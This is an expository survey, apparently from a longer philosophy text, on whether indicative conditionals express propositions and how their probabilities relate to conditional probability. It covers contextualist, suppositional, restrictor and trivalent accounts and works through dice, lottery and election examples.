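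To get such answers, Bacon gives up cautious strengthening for antecedents that contain conditionals, and uses much longer sequences. In van Fraassen's model, if D is false at the start of a sequence, we move on one world at a time, so the next candidates still depend on the rolls that made D false. Bacon instead skips an infinite block of worlds, so each candidate is a fresh draw. D has a probability of 2/3, so "if D, it was a two" has a probability of 1/6 + 1/3 × 1/6 + 1/9 × 1/6 + …, or 1/4, as the equation requires. Kaufmann's *Bernoulli Semantics and Ordinal Semantics for Conditionals* (2022) compares this theory with one based on van Fraassen's shorter sequences.

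Bacon also makes explicit that evidence has two jobs. The evidence that is salient in a conversation determines which proposition a conditional expresses, and a person's own evidence determines how probable she should find it. Writing A →E B for the proposition expressed when E is salient, he replaces Stalnaker's thesis with this one:

P(A →E B) = P(B|A), if P is a rational state of belief for someone whose total evidence is E.

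When the two bodies of evidence differ, the equation can fail. Suppose you know there is a 10% chance that someone tossed a fair coin, and that a friend will hear about it only if the coin was tossed and landed tails. If she has heard nothing, she can truly say "If it was tossed, it landed heads". If she has heard, she would be saying something false. So from your point of view, there is a 95% chance that what she would express is true, although your own credence in heads, given that the coin was tossed, is 1/2.

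Bacon gives a second argument for letting speakers who know different things express different propositions with the same conditional. A car drove in a straight line until it ran out of fuel, somewhere between 0 and 100 miles away, with every distance equally likely. One person searches the last 30 miles, doesn't find it, and concludes that it went at most 70. Another stays at home. Both consider "If the car went at least 50 miles, it went exactly 60". The searcher's conditional credence is about 1/20 and the other person's is about 1/50. Suppose the searcher also gave 1/20 to the proposition the person at home expresses. The person at home thinks it 7/10 likely that the car went at most 70 miles, so he would have to give that proposition at least 7/10 × 1/20, or 0.035, but he gives it only 0.02.

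If the proposition a conditional expresses depends on the speaker's exact credences, a slight change in them can change what she says. Bacon needs the proposition to vary only with her evidence. People with the same evidence then express the same proposition even if their credences differ, but Hall's theorem applies to them. Ed, who thinks the die is fair, must be certain that one-sixth of the rolls in the endless sequence are ones, while Fay, who gives a one a probability of 1/4, must be certain that a quarter of them are.

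### Standoffs

Gibbard described cases in which two people correctly reach opposite conditionals. Pete is playing poker against Stone and must either fold or call, in which case they compare hands. Zack has seen Stone's hand and signalled it to Pete, so Zack knows that Pete will call only if Pete has the better hand. Jack has seen both hands and knows that Pete's is worse. Zack and Jack leave the room before Pete decides. Zack sends Gibbard a note that reads "If Pete called, he won", and Jack sends one that reads "If Pete called, he lost". Gibbard trusts them both and concludes that Pete folded.

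If the notes expressed propositions by a fixed rule, we would expect at most one of them to be true. One might say that only Jack is right, since he knows who held the better hand. But in a case from Williamson, which van Rooij and colleagues quote, two engineers called East and West make opposing reports, though neither has made a mistake or knows more than the other. A detector at a faulty nuclear plant controls several warning lights. If the detector is working, the lights are all red when the core is overheating and all green when it isn't. If the detector isn't working, each light is red or green at random. East sees a red light and reports "If the detector is working, the core is overheating". West sees a different light, which is green, and reports "If the detector is working, the core is not overheating".

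Stalnaker's rule makes both reports true. The detector is broken, so the truth of each report depends on a selected world. The core is overheating in every world that is live for East and where the detector works, but in no such world for West. It's unclear, though, what a hearer learns if she doesn't know what the engineers saw. Gibbard took the case to show that conditionals don't express propositions. According to Edgington, Stalnaker later became more ambivalent about whether they do, though he still considers his original theory a serious candidate.

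Bacon answers that a hearer can know what a speaker said without knowing his evidence. She needs to know only that the content depends on East's evidence, whatever that is, just as you could work out under what conditions your friend's remark about the coin would be true. In *Indicative conditionals*, Bradley allows for uncertainty about which proposition a conditional expresses. He makes the probability that the conditional is true depend partly on the probabilities of the contexts that determine that proposition.

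The controller who receives both reports can still infer that the detector isn't working. Whatever proposition East expressed, it entails that the detector isn't working or the core is overheating. West's entails that the detector isn't working or the core is not overheating. If both are true, the detector isn't working. So contextualists can explain her conclusion as well as Williamson can with the material conditional.

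It is harder for them to explain how Williamson's controller could pass the reports on. She accepts both conditionals and repeats them to herself. If she still thinks the detector might be working, the two sentences conflict when she says both. In *Sly Pete in Dynamic Semantics*, Goldstein holds that a hearer given such a pair of reports accepts neither conditional, only that the antecedent is false. With most testimony, a hearer who believes what she is told can say it herself, so Goldstein concludes that accepting a conditional isn't believing a proposition. On his theory, a hearer accepts "if A, B" by discarding the worlds where A is true and B is false, and she can accept it only while she thinks A is possible. Williams (2008), in *Conversation and conditionals*, keeps a nearest-world theory. According to Goldstein, that theory lets someone who has ruled out the antecedent trivially accept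 both conditionals, so the controller could repeat them.

It isn't clear that real hearers would accept both reports. Van Rooij and colleagues know of no data showing that they would, and *Williamson on conditionals and testimony* argues that people typically won't take such conflicting conditionals at face value. A sensible controller, for example, might ask the engineers how they knew. If hearers don't accept both reports, Williamson's case for the material conditional is weaker, and the problem of passing on the reports is less pressing for contextualists.

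Ciardelli and Ommundsen describe a case in which three players each draw a marble from an urn that holds a red, a blue and a yellow one, and see only their own. Carla draws yellow. An observer says, "If Carla did not draw yellow, she drew blue." The player with the red marble is certain that this is right, because only blue and yellow are left for Carla. The player with the blue marble is certain that it is wrong. If the remark expressed a proposition, it would have to be true at every world compatible with what the first player knows and false at every world compatible with what the second knows. The actual world is compatible with what both know, so the proposition would have to be both true and false there.

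Contextualists can't reply that two speakers expressed two propositions, because only the observer spoke. They can say that the observer expressed one proposition and each player judges what the sentence would mean if she said it herself. But then neither player's certainty is about what the observer said. Suppose the observer knows nothing about who drew what, and we use random sequences of draws to find the content of the remark. The player with red thinks Carla is equally likely to have blue or yellow. If Carla has blue, the remark is true. If she has yellow, it is true in half the sequences, since the first draw in which she doesn't have yellow is equally likely to give her blue or red. The player with red should be only 75% confident in what the observer said, and by similar reasoning the player with blue should be 25% confident. But it would be odd to tell either player that she has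 misjudged the remark.

### What did Alice say?

Ciardelli and Ommundsen raise a similar problem about a remark we overhear. Someone has rolled a fair die, and Alice, who hasn't seen it, guesses "If it was low, it was a two". It is natural to say that the probability that Alice is right is 1/3. Ciardelli and Ommundsen say that the probability that she is right given that the roll was even is 1. But as they argued in defending import-export, a fixed proposition with a probability of 1/3 can have a probability of at most 2/3 given an even roll. The random-sequence account makes it 5/9. Both probabilities are about what Alice has already said, so supposing later that the roll was even shouldn't change the content of her remark.

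A contextualist could still let the proposition change. The content of Alice's remark would then vary with each hearer and each supposition, so she would express no single proposition. Ciardelli and Ommundsen call these varying contents private propositions. They have no conclusive objection to such a view, and mention that Brian Weatherson has defended a similar one, though his doesn't predict the answers 1/3 and 1. But on the common account of assertion, a speaker puts forward a proposition that her audience can accept or reject. A conditional remark doesn't do this if every hearer supplies a different proposition.

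The other option is to keep one proposition and deny that the second answer is 1. Khoo and Mandelkern's example with "what she said" supports this. People may answer 1 because an even roll can't prove Alice wrong. If she had bet on her guess, she would have either won or got her money back. That would explain the answer without requiring her remark to be true when the roll was a four.

Other judgements suggest that a conditional can be true although its antecedent is false. In an example from Boylan and Mandelkern, Ginger picks one of 100 coins, of which 60 have two heads, 20 are fair and 20 have two tails. After looking at the coin, she flips it only a third of the time if it has two heads, but always flips it otherwise. The probability of heads given a flip is 1/2. Yet someone who bet on "If Ginger flips the coin she chooses, it will land heads", and then found that the coin had two heads,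 could insist on having won even if Ginger never flipped it. If bets are settled this way, the conditional's probability is 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. Contextualists can get this figure by selecting only worlds in which she has the same coin. The example supports the idea that such sentences sometimes express propositions, but the probability of the proposition here differs from the conditional probability it was supposed to match.

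Lewis asked how people could disagree about a conditional if its content depended on their beliefs. The New York University handout lists this among "bad objections", and Bacon has part of an answer. When someone asserts a conditional, the hearer's relevant evidence usually comes to match the speaker's, so they are normally considering the same proposition. But this doesn't help with the players who drew the red and blue marbles, since neither knows what the other knows. On the supposition that Carla did not draw yellow, the player with the red marble is certain that she drew blue, and the player with the blue marble is certain that she drew red. This describes their disagreement completely, using only ordinary propositions about marbles.

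## Can conditionals have probabilities without expressing propositions?

On the suppositional view, every indicative conditional works like the remark about Carla's marble. A person who judges "if A, B" supposes A and judges B on that supposition, and there is no third proposition for her to judge. Adams developed this view in terms of probability, and Edgington and Jonathan Bennett later defended it at length. The view also covers conditional questions and commands, which nobody takes to express propositions. Someone who says "If Ann is out, is Bob home?" asks about Bob on the supposition that Ann is out, and someone who says "If Ann is out, leave a note" gives a command on that supposition. Ciardelli (2021), in *Restriction without Quantification*, counts this generality in the view's favour, but thinks people have been kept from accepting the view because it lacks a precise theory of meaning.

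### Cutting down and rescaling

Adams began with the probabilities of sentences and defined conditional probability by the ratio formula. Ciardelli and Ommundsen instead represent a state of belief as a set of worlds with weights that add up to 1. To suppose A, a person removes the worlds where A is false and divides the remaining weights by P(A), so that they add up to 1 again. The person with the covered die did this when she set aside the high worlds. The probability of "if A, B" is then the probability of B in the remaining worlds.

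If B is an ordinary proposition, this gives the same result as the ratio formula. Ciardelli and Ommundsen regard the formula as a convenient way to calculate the result, but one we can't assume will work when B is itself a conditional. They keep standard probability theory for credences in propositions, and deny only that the number we attach to a conditional is a credence in a proposition.

Consider "if it was even, then if it was low, it was a two". Supposing that the roll was even leaves worlds 2, 4 and 6. Supposing that it was also low leaves only world 2, so the probability is 1. But suppose "if it was low, it was a two" is a proposition, C, with a probability of 1/3.

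1. By Adams' thesis, extended to this sentence, its probability is P(C|even).
2. By the ratio formula, this is P(C and even)/P(even).
3. "C and even" can't be more probable than C, so the numerator is at most 1/3.
4. P(even) is 1/2, so the probability of the whole sentence is at most 2/3.

Ciardelli and Ommundsen think we can use our ordinary judgements to decide which step to reject. We are certain of the nested conditional, and we give the simple one a probability of 1/3. If we learn that the roll was even, we become certain of the simple one too. Adams' thesis fits all three judgements, so they conclude that the mistake must be in applying the laws for propositions to C. Contextualists conclude instead that C changes when we suppose that the roll was even.

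The limit of 2/3 makes sense for a proposition because removing half the total weight can at most double the proposition's share of what is left. A conditional probability can rise by much more. Suppose a lottery has 10,000 tickets and one winner. The conditional "if one of the first hundred tickets won, ticket 1 did" has a probability of 1/100. If we then learn that none of tickets 2 to 100 won, which was 99.01% likely, the conditional becomes certain. Learning the same thing could raise our credence in an ordinary proposition from 1% to only about 1.01%.

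The law of total probability fails for the same reason. Given that the roll was even, it is certain that if it was low, it was a two. Given that it was odd, this is certainly not so. Even and odd are equally likely, so the law would give

1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2,

but the conditional's probability is 1/3. Vandenburgh (2020), in *Triviality Results, Conditional Probability, and Restrictor Conditionals*, derives a version of the law that does hold for conditionals. As with the two boxes of tickets, the weights are also probabilities on the supposition of the antecedent. Only one of the three low numbers is even, so the weights are 1/3 and 2/3:

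1 × 1/3 + 0 × 2/3 = 1/3.

Lewis's proof used the unconditional weights. With the right ones, his calculation simply returns P(B|A).

The emphasis on worlds also fills a gap in Adams' theory. Suppose Alice guesses "if it was low, it was a two" and Bob guesses "if it was high, it was a six". Given that the roll was even, the natural probabilities of their being right are 1 for Alice and 1/2 for Bob. We get both by removing the odd worlds and then supposing the antecedent. To use the ratio formula for Bob, we would need the probability of "it was even, and if it was high, it was a six", which Adams' theory doesn't supply. McGee later extended the theory to such compounds, but Ciardelli and Ommundsen calculate that his extension gives 5/9 for Alice and 4/9 for Bob.

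Ciardelli and Ommundsen find further support in sentences with "might" and "probably". Some philosophers had argued for independent reasons that these sentences don't express propositions, and others have since proved triviality results for them. Ciardelli and Ommundsen know of no such result for sentences that everyone agrees are factual, which suggests that the problem comes from a type of sentence and not from probability theory. This pattern is weaker evidence against contextualism, because a contextualist can also say that what "might" expresses depends on the speaker's information.

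### Are these numbers really probabilities?

Lewis objected in 1976 that if the numbers we assign to conditionals break the laws of probability, we gain nothing by calling them probabilities. Ciardelli and Ommundsen answer by comparing probability to logical consequence. Logicians who reject parts of classical logic still offer theories of what follows from what, because people had a notion of consequence before classical logic existed. People also had a notion of probability before it had axioms, and they apply it to conditionals.

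This justifies calling the numbers probabilities, but Lewis could still ask whether numbers that break the laws of probability are useful. They do obey the laws as long as the supposition stays the same. "If it was low, it was a one", "if it was low, it was a two" and "if it was low, it was a three" each have a probability of 1/3, and these add up to 1. As Vandenburgh points out, conditional probabilities given a fixed A form an ordinary probability distribution. The laws fail only when we combine judgements made on different suppositions, or treat a conditional as part of the space of possibilities. The numbers also give fair prices for bets that are called off if the antecedent is false.

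A more serious worry is that the view explains too much. Ciardelli and Ommundsen accept that it makes Adams' thesis in a sense trivially true, because asking for the probability of a conditional is just asking for a probability under a supposition. But in the experiments, some people rated conditionals with irrelevant antecedents, such as the one about Sophia's shoes, well below their own conditional probabilities. Supporters of the view have to say these ratings also reflected something else, such as how odd the sentence sounded.

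### Compounds

Lewis also complained that without conditional propositions we lose the standard account of "and", "or" and "not" whenever they apply to conditionals. He didn't consider this objection conclusive. Ciardelli and Ommundsen reply that we need a more general account of these words anyway, because they also join questions, as in "Where are you going, and when will you come back?" Few people think that questions express propositions.

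They also argue that the standard account gets compounds of conditionals wrong. For example, "if it was even, it was a two, and if it was odd, it was a one or a three" seems to mean that the roll was three or lower, so its probability should be 1/2. But the first conditional has a probability of only 1/3, and if both conditionals expressed propositions with the probabilities we give them, their conjunction could not be more probable than that.

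Bets show how this can happen. Suppose someone bets on both halves of the conjunction. If the roll was even, the second bet lapses and she wins the first only with a two. If it was odd, the first lapses and she wins the second with a one or a three. Exactly one bet is always in force, and she wins it exactly when the roll was low. Each half applies to only some of the possible rolls, but together they cover all of them. The material conditional also gives the conjunction a probability of 1/2, but it gives the two halves probabilities of 2/3 and 5/6, whereas people would say 1/3 and 2/3.

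The material conditional gives worse results with "or". It makes "if A and B, C" entail "either if A, C, or if B, C". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample about an unseen figure. If the figure is a triangle and equiangular, it is equilateral, but it doesn't follow that either it is equilateral if it's a triangle, or it is equilateral if it's equiangular.

Compounds of conditionals are hard for every theory to handle, but the suppositional view has particular trouble when a conditional is the antecedent. To suppose A, we remove the worlds where A is false. In "If it broke if it was dropped, it was fragile", the antecedent isn't true or false at each world, so we can't use this rule to decide which worlds to remove. Ciardelli and Ommundsen suggest that we suppose a conditional by making sure that our hypothetical state has a certain property, here that it supports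 "it broke" on the supposition "it was dropped", but they leave the details open. Some of Adams' followers instead try to paraphrase each intelligible compound, in its context, without the inner conditional. Edgington thinks a systematic theory would be better, and others have tried to build one with a third truth value or with sequences of worlds.

### Reagan, Carter and Anderson

The best-known puzzle about compounds is the election argument that Liu used to compare standards of validity. It comes from McGee (1985), in *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens*:

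- If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
- A Republican will win.
- Therefore, if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

If Reagan has a 90% chance of winning, Carter 9% and Anderson 1%, the first premise is certain and the second is 91% probable, but the conclusion has a probability of only 0.01/0.10, or 10%. This is why McGee gave up modus ponens for conditionals like the first premise. He thought logicians had generalized too quickly from simple conditionals. Lo Guercio and Rubin (2024) write that his examples "haunt the literature on conditionals to this day".

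A defender of the material conditional can save modus ponens by accepting the conclusion, which on that reading means only that Reagan or Anderson will win. People who had seen the polls would not accept the conclusion. Stalnaker can reject the first premise. In the nearest world where a Republican wins, the winner is almost certainly Reagan, and in the nearest world to that one where Reagan loses, the winner is almost certainly Carter. But that makes "if a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Carter will" true, and Edgington says we don't understand such sentences this way.

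On the suppositional view, the argument isn't an instance of modus ponens, because "if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" is not a proposition we could detach from the first premise. Its form is "if A and B, C; A; so if B, C". Edgington shows that this form is invalid by letting C be the same as A. The first premise is then trivial, which leaves the inference from A to "if B, A". This inference is invalid because someone can be almost sure that Sue is teaching a class now, but not think that she is teaching it if she had a bad accident on the way there.

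We can also trace the failure to the law of total probability. If the conclusion were a proposition, it would be at least 91% probable, because it is certain given a Republican win, which is 91% probable. But a person who supposes that Reagan loses must lower her probability for a Republican win to 10%. McGee's reasoning about Sherlock Holmes went wrong in the same way.

Another of McGee's examples shows that insisting that modus ponens preserves truth seems to have a strange result. McGee sees what looks like a large fish in a fisherman's net. He believes that it is a fish, and that if it is a fish, then if it has lungs, it's a lungfish. But lungfish are rare, so he thinks that if it has lungs, it is more likely to be a porpoise. Suppose that linguists discover truth conditions for "if" and prove that modus ponens preserves truth. Someone with McGee's beliefs who also believed that both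 premises were true would have to conclude that "if it has lungs, it's a lungfish" is true, while not believing that if it has lungs, it's a lungfish. She could avoid this by believing the premises without believing that they are true, but that seems just as strange. McGee notes that this wouldn't trouble Adams, who doubted that conditionals are true or false.

The election also yields an apparent counterexample to modus tollens, which *From McGee's puzzle to the Lottery Paradox* traces to earlier work by Christopher Gauker. The first premise is that if a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. The second is that if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson won't. It seems to follow that a Republican won't win. The premises have probabilities of 1 and 0.9, but the conclusion has a probability of 0.09. The suppositional reply is the same, because this argument also treats a conditional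 consequent as something that could be false.

### "If" as a restrictor

Linguists have developed a related view from sentences such as "Usually, if Mary visits, she brings her dog". Lewis argued in 1975 that the "if" in such sentences restricts "usually" to certain cases, here Mary's visits, rather than joining two sentences into a conditional proposition. On his account, the whole sentence means that she brings her dog on most of her visits. Kratzer argued in *Conditional Necessity and Possibility* (1979) that "if"-clauses also restrict other operators, including "must", "might" and "probably". She later described the traditional treatment of "if" as a connective between two sentences as a syntactic mistake.

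This works well for "Probably, if it was even, it was above three". The "if"-clause restricts "probably" to worlds 2, 4 and 6. The number is above three in two of these three equally likely worlds, so the sentence is true. No conditional proposition needs to have a probability of 2/3. Kratzer can therefore explain why people switch freely between "the probability of B given A is 2/3" and "it is 2/3 likely that if A, B" without accepting Stalnaker's thesis.

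The plain conditional "if it was even, it was above three" contains no word for the "if"-clause to restrict. Kratzer supplies a silent one, usually a "must" about what the relevant information rules out. The sentence then means that if the roll was even, it must have been above three. But Ciardelli argues that someone who hears the plain sentence as a guess would call it 2/3 likely, whereas the sentence with "must" is certainly false because the roll could have been a two. A silent "probably" would be no better, because "probably, if A, B" is compatible with A being true and B false, while "if A, B" isn't.

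The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds an example about denial. Suppose someone says, "It is certainly not the case that Jane will accept if they offer her the job, but she might well accept if they offer it." This sounds contradictory. If the conditional contained a silent "must", the statement would be sensible, since it would mean only that her acceptance is possible but not guaranteed.

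Ciardelli proposes that "if" only restricts a person's information. The force of "must" comes from asserting the conditional, which expresses full acceptance. A person fully accepts "if A, B" only if B is true at all her live A-worlds. "Might" and "probably" express weaker attitudes. "Might" requires B to be true at only some of those worlds, and "probably" requires B to be true at worlds with enough of the weight. Asking how likely a conditional is doesn't express acceptance, so no "must" affects the answer. Edgington suggests a similar compromise, on which "If you buy a lottery ticket, you will lose" may need a "probably" before anyone should assert it, but isn't false without one.

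These proposals also explain why some "if" sentences do state facts. "If you don't give a presentation, you have to submit a paper" can describe the rules of a course, because the "if"-clause restricts "have to". Ciardelli and Ommundsen apply the suppositional view only where "if" restricts a state of information.

### Does triviality return?

Many linguists have assumed that Kratzer's theory avoids the triviality results because it contains no conditional connective. Charlow (2015) argues in *Triviality For Restrictor Conditionals* that the results still apply. If a plain conditional contains a silent "must", it expresses a proposition about what the relevant information settles, and propositions have probabilities. We can apply the proof to "if it was low, it must have been a two", taking the relevant information to be the listener's.

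1. Suppose the listener learns that the roll was a two. Every live world is now a two, so she is certain of the conditional.
2. Suppose she learns instead that it wasn't a two. Some low worlds are still live, but none of them is a two, so she is certain that the conditional is false.
3. By the law of total probability, her present credence in the conditional is 1 × 1/6 + 0 × 5/6, or 1/6. This is just her credence in a two.

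The proof requires only that a person accept the conditional when she learns the consequent and reject it when she learns that the consequent is false, provided the antecedent is still possible. It doesn't assume Adams' thesis.

But 1/6 can't be the right figure for this sentence either. A listener who knows only that the die is fair is certain that a low roll need not have been a two, so her credence in the sentence should be 0. Charlow recognizes this difficulty. In a fair lottery with three tickets, "ticket 1 must have won" has probability 0 before the draw is announced, and ordinary conditionalization can never raise that probability. Yet anyone who learns that ticket 1 won will accept the sentence. He proposes to treat a sentence's conditional probability as the probability it has after one learns the condition, even where the ratio formula gives a different value, and the proof then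 works.

A defender of Kratzer can answer that "must" expresses one proposition before the listener learns the result and another afterwards. Charlow objects, though not conclusively, that people can be wrong about what must be so, which suggests that a speaker's own information doesn't determine what she is talking about. Even if the defense succeeds, his main point stands. Others who believe in conditional propositions already appeal to changing content, so Kratzer's theory is not a special exception.

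Vandenburgh replies that Charlow's proof puts the conditional back into the probability function as a complete proposition, which is the mistake the restrictor view was meant to correct. He proposes more generally that whenever we evaluate a conditional over a set of worlds, the antecedent restricts that set, even if the sentence contains no word such as "probably". On his view, a person's credence in "if A, B" is her credence in B after restricting her worlds to A, and the law of total probability holds only with the corrected weights.

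This blocks the proof, but the principle restates the suppositional view. Kratzer's silent "must" could still explain why nobody should flatly assert "if it was even, it was above three" of a covered die, but it would not affect how strongly anyone believes the conditional.

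## Does a third truth value solve the problem?

On the suppositional view, conditionals have no truth values, so the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "if", which combine truth values, don't apply to them. In 1935 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed that conditionals are true or false only at some worlds. On his account, "if A, B" has the truth value of B at worlds where A is true. At other worlds it is neither true nor false, a third value that logicians often call "void". "If it was low, it was a two" is then true at world 2, false at worlds 1 and 3, and void at the high worlds.

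This fits how people often talk once they know the facts. Cantwell's *Indicative conditionals: the logic of assertion* (2006) gives the example "If Jim went to the party, Mary went as well". If both went, we tell the speaker that she was right. If Jim went without Mary, we tell her that she was wrong, and if he stayed at home, we tell her neither. Even Adams, who doubted that conditionals are true or false, admitted that we feel compelled to call them verified in the first case and falsified in the second. But the experiment with the falling chip showed that many people don't answer "neither" when the antecedent is false.

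### Counting only some of the worlds

For someone who knows only that the die is fair, the chance that "if it was low, it was a two" is true is just 1/6. But half of her credence is in worlds where the conditional is void. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2024), in *Probability for Trivalent Conditionals*, therefore define the probability of a sentence S as the chance that it is true given that it has a truth value:

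P(S) = P(S is true) / (P(S is true) + P(S is false)).

For the die, this is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. For any simple conditional, the numerator is P(A and B) and the denominator is P(A), so Adams' thesis follows. For a sentence that is true or false at every world, the denominator is 1, so the definition gives the sentence's ordinary probability.

Égré and his colleagues justify the definition in terms of bets. Suppose someone bets a dollar on the conditional at each of 600 rolls, and gets her dollar back whenever the roll is high. If each number comes up 100 times, she gets $300 back from the high rolls. To break even, she must collect the other $300 from the 100 twos, so each win has to pay $3, including her stake, which corresponds to a probability of 1/3.

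Lewis's proof now fails at its first line, the law of total probability. The weights in that line count the high worlds, which have no effect on the conditional's probability. Schwarz (2026), in *Lewis 1969 on the probability of conditionals*, traces the error to a rule the line depends on: the probability of "X and Y" is the probability of Y times the probability of X given Y.

This rule fails for "if it was low, it was even". The conditional is certain given that the roll was even. The rule therefore gives "it was even, and if it was low, it was even" a probability of 1/2. De Finetti counts a conjunction as true if both parts are true, false if either part is false, and void otherwise. This conjunction is true at world 2, void at worlds 4 and 6, and false at the three odd worlds, so its probability is 1/4.

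De Finetti's conditional is the same for everyone, and its probability is P(B|A) in every state of belief that gives A positive probability. No set of worlds meets both conditions. But as Schwarz explains, the third value just associates a conditional with two regions of worlds. One region contains the worlds to consider, and the other divides them into those where the conditional is true and those where it is false. For a simple conditional, the regions come from A and B, which were already the content of the conditional belief. So the third value adds little to the suppositional view unless it also explains compounds.

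### The proposal Lewis abandoned

Lewis had a similar idea in a textbook on confirmation theory that he gave up writing in 1969, though the manuscript appeared only in 2023. He suggested that "if A, B" has the truth conditions of the material conditional but also presupposes A. He defined a new measure of probability that sets aside the worlds where a sentence's presupposition is false. The material conditional about the die is true at worlds 2, 4, 5 and 6. Setting aside the high worlds (4, 5 and 6) leaves three worlds, and the conditional is true at only one of them, world 2.

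Daniel Nolan, reviewing the manuscripts in 2026, wrote that the proposal seems to fail for the same reasons as many other attempts to equate the two probabilities. Schwarz disagrees. The triviality proofs assume the ordinary laws of probability, and Lewis's new measure violates those laws in much the same way as de Finetti's does.

The proposal is incomplete, however, because Lewis gave no rule for the presuppositions of compounds. "If A, then if B, C" might presuppose only A, or both A and B. Schwarz prefers the second option, which gives the sentence the probability of C given A and B, as import-export requires. Calling A a presupposition is also odd. Someone who says "If Ann is out, Bob is home" does not take it for granted that Ann is out, and it would be bizarre for a listener to protest that they didn't know she was.

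Schwarz suspects that Lewis saw these difficulties and realized that the new measure was not an ordinary probability measure. This would fit Lewis's later objection to calling such numbers probabilities.

### Two rules for "and"

De Finetti's rule for "and" gives the wrong result for a common kind of sentence. Égré and colleagues use an example like this: "John will go to the beach tomorrow if it's sunny, and to the museum if it isn't." Whatever the weather, one of the two antecedents is false, so one half of the sentence is void. De Finetti's rule then makes the whole sentence either void or false, never true. Its probability is 0 if there is any chance that John will do something else, however likely he is to follow the plan. Yet if it's sunny and John goes to the beach, the prediction seems to have been correct.

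In 1968 William Cooper proposed a rule on which a void part makes no difference to a conjunction:

| One part | Other part | "And" (de Finetti) | "And" (Cooper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | void | void | true |
| void | void | void | void |
| false | any value | false | false |

Under Cooper's rule, the sentence about John is true if it is sunny and he goes to the beach, or if it is not sunny and he goes to the museum. Suppose the chance of sun is 0.6, the chance of the beach given sun is 0.9, and the chance of the museum given no sun is 0.5. The sentence's probability is then 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74. Cantwell reports some evidence that people follow this rule. Michael McDermott asked people about a prediction that a die will show a six if it lands above three, and a one if it lands below three. They tended to call it true if the die showed a one or a six, and neither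 true nor false if it showed a three.

Schwarz points out that adding something everybody already knows to a conditional can double its probability. Consider "the die has six faces, and if it was low, it was a two". At each high world the first half is true and the second is void, so the whole sentence is true there by Cooper's rule. The sentence is therefore true at the same worlds as the material conditional and has probability 2/3, while the original conditional has probability 1/3.

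Égré and colleagues accept that a conjunction can be more probable than one of its parts, and defend this by appeal to bets. If the roll was high, a bet on the conditional alone lapses, while a bet on the conjunction of the conditional and "the die has six faces" wins. Bets would work this way if Cooper's rule were right, but a bookmaker is very unlikely to pay out on the second bet just because the die has six faces.

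Cantwell gives another example. Suppose the probability that Lucy entered yesterday's race is 0.9, and the probability that she won if she entered is also 0.9. Cooper's rule makes "If she entered, she won, and if she didn't enter, she won" true whenever she won, so the sentence has a probability of 0.81. But its second half is certainly wrong, because nobody wins a race without entering it. McDermott was prepared to accept this result for a similar sentence.

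No other table of this kind can avoid the problem. When the sun shines and John goes to the beach, the sentence about him joins a true part to a void part. The sentence about the die's six faces does the same when the roll was high. A rule that depends only on the truth values of the parts must give both sentences the same value, but we want the first to be true and the second void. Lewis's presuppositions allow more flexibility. Schwarz suggests that incompatible presuppositions might cancel each other, as in the sentence about John, while a conditional joined to a tautology keeps its presupposition. But neither he nor Lewis has a general rule that implies these results.

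### Nested conditionals and valid inferences

Égré, Rossi and Sprenger accept the drawback of Cooper's rule because it helps them prove that, for any compound of conditionals, some simple conditional has the same truth value at every world. For example, "if A, then if B, C" reduces to "if A and B, C", and the denial of "if A, B" reduces to "if A, not B". The proof also uses Cooper's rule for "if", which gives a conditional with a void antecedent the same value as its consequent, whereas de Finetti makes the conditional void. Adams had already paraphrased a conjunction of conditionals in the way Cooper's table requires, but he did so by stipulation.

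On these rules, "if it was even, then if it was low, it was a two" is true at world 2 and void everywhere else, so its probability is 1. Égré and his colleagues define the probability of B given A, for sentences of any complexity, as the probability of "if A, B". Stalnaker's thesis then holds without restriction by definition. The more informative result is that these conditional probabilities behave like ordinary ones in almost all other respects. The main exception is that they don't obey the ratio formula.

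Stalnaker's contradiction came from the sentence "either it was low, or if it was low it was a two". A void part makes no difference to an "or" sentence either, so this one is false at the high worlds and true at the low ones. Its probability is therefore 1/2, not the 2/3 that Stalnaker's proof required. The probability of a two given this sentence is 1/3, which is also the probability of the corresponding conditional.

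A third truth value works less well when the antecedent is itself a conditional. Gibbard's "If it broke if it was dropped, it was fragile" reduces to "if it wasn't dropped or it broke, it was fragile". Suppose a shop has 100 cups, half of them fragile, and a cup breaks when dropped if and only if it is fragile. Someone has dropped ten of them, five of which were fragile. The antecedent is true of the 90 cups nobody dropped and the five that broke. Fifty of these 95 cups are fragile, so the reduced sentence has a probability of about 53% for a given cup, though Gibbard's sentence seems certain.

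De Finetti's rule for "if" gives the right answer here, because it leaves only the five broken cups to consider. Cantwell, who uses Cooper's rule, replies that Gibbard's sentence really means "if it was dropped, then if it broke, it was fragile". This reading also makes the sentence certain, but it requires denying that the English sentence has a conditional as its antecedent.

Égré and colleagues count an inference as valid if its conclusion is never false at a world where none of its premises is false. By their definition of probability, a person is certain of a sentence exactly when it is false at none of her live worlds, so valid inferences preserve certainty. If validity instead meant preserving truth, "if B, A" would follow from "if A, B", since "if A, B" is true only where A and B both are. From "if it was a two, it was low" we could then infer "if it was low, it was a two".

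*Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals* (Égré, Rossi and Sprenger 2022) uses Adams' test for premises that are merely probable, and the test now covers compounds as well. The inference from "A or B" to "if not A, B" and McGee's argument about Reagan and Anderson both meet the standard for certain premises but fail the one for merely probable premises. Truth conditions thus explain both standards that Liu compared.

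Cantwell also observes that if a speaker flatly asserts both premises of McGee's argument to someone who hasn't seen the polls, the hearer can justifiably infer that Anderson will win if Reagan doesn't. The hearer seems to treat as settled what the speaker only thought very likely.

### A bet with a refund

Other theorists replace the value "void" with a number. Vann McGee and Richard Jeffrey developed theories of this kind. *Conditional random quantities and compounds of conditionals* (Gilio and Sanfilippo, 2013) presents a version based on de Finetti's work on betting, in which "if A, B" has the value 1 if A and B are true, 0 if A is true and B is false, and P(B|A) if A is false.

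The value P(B|A) is the refund on a bet. Suppose someone pays a price p for a ticket on "if A, B". She gets a dollar if A and B are both true, nothing if only A is true, and her money back if A is false. The price is fair if it equals what she can expect to receive:

p = P(A and B) × 1 + P(A and not B) × 0 + P(not A) × p.

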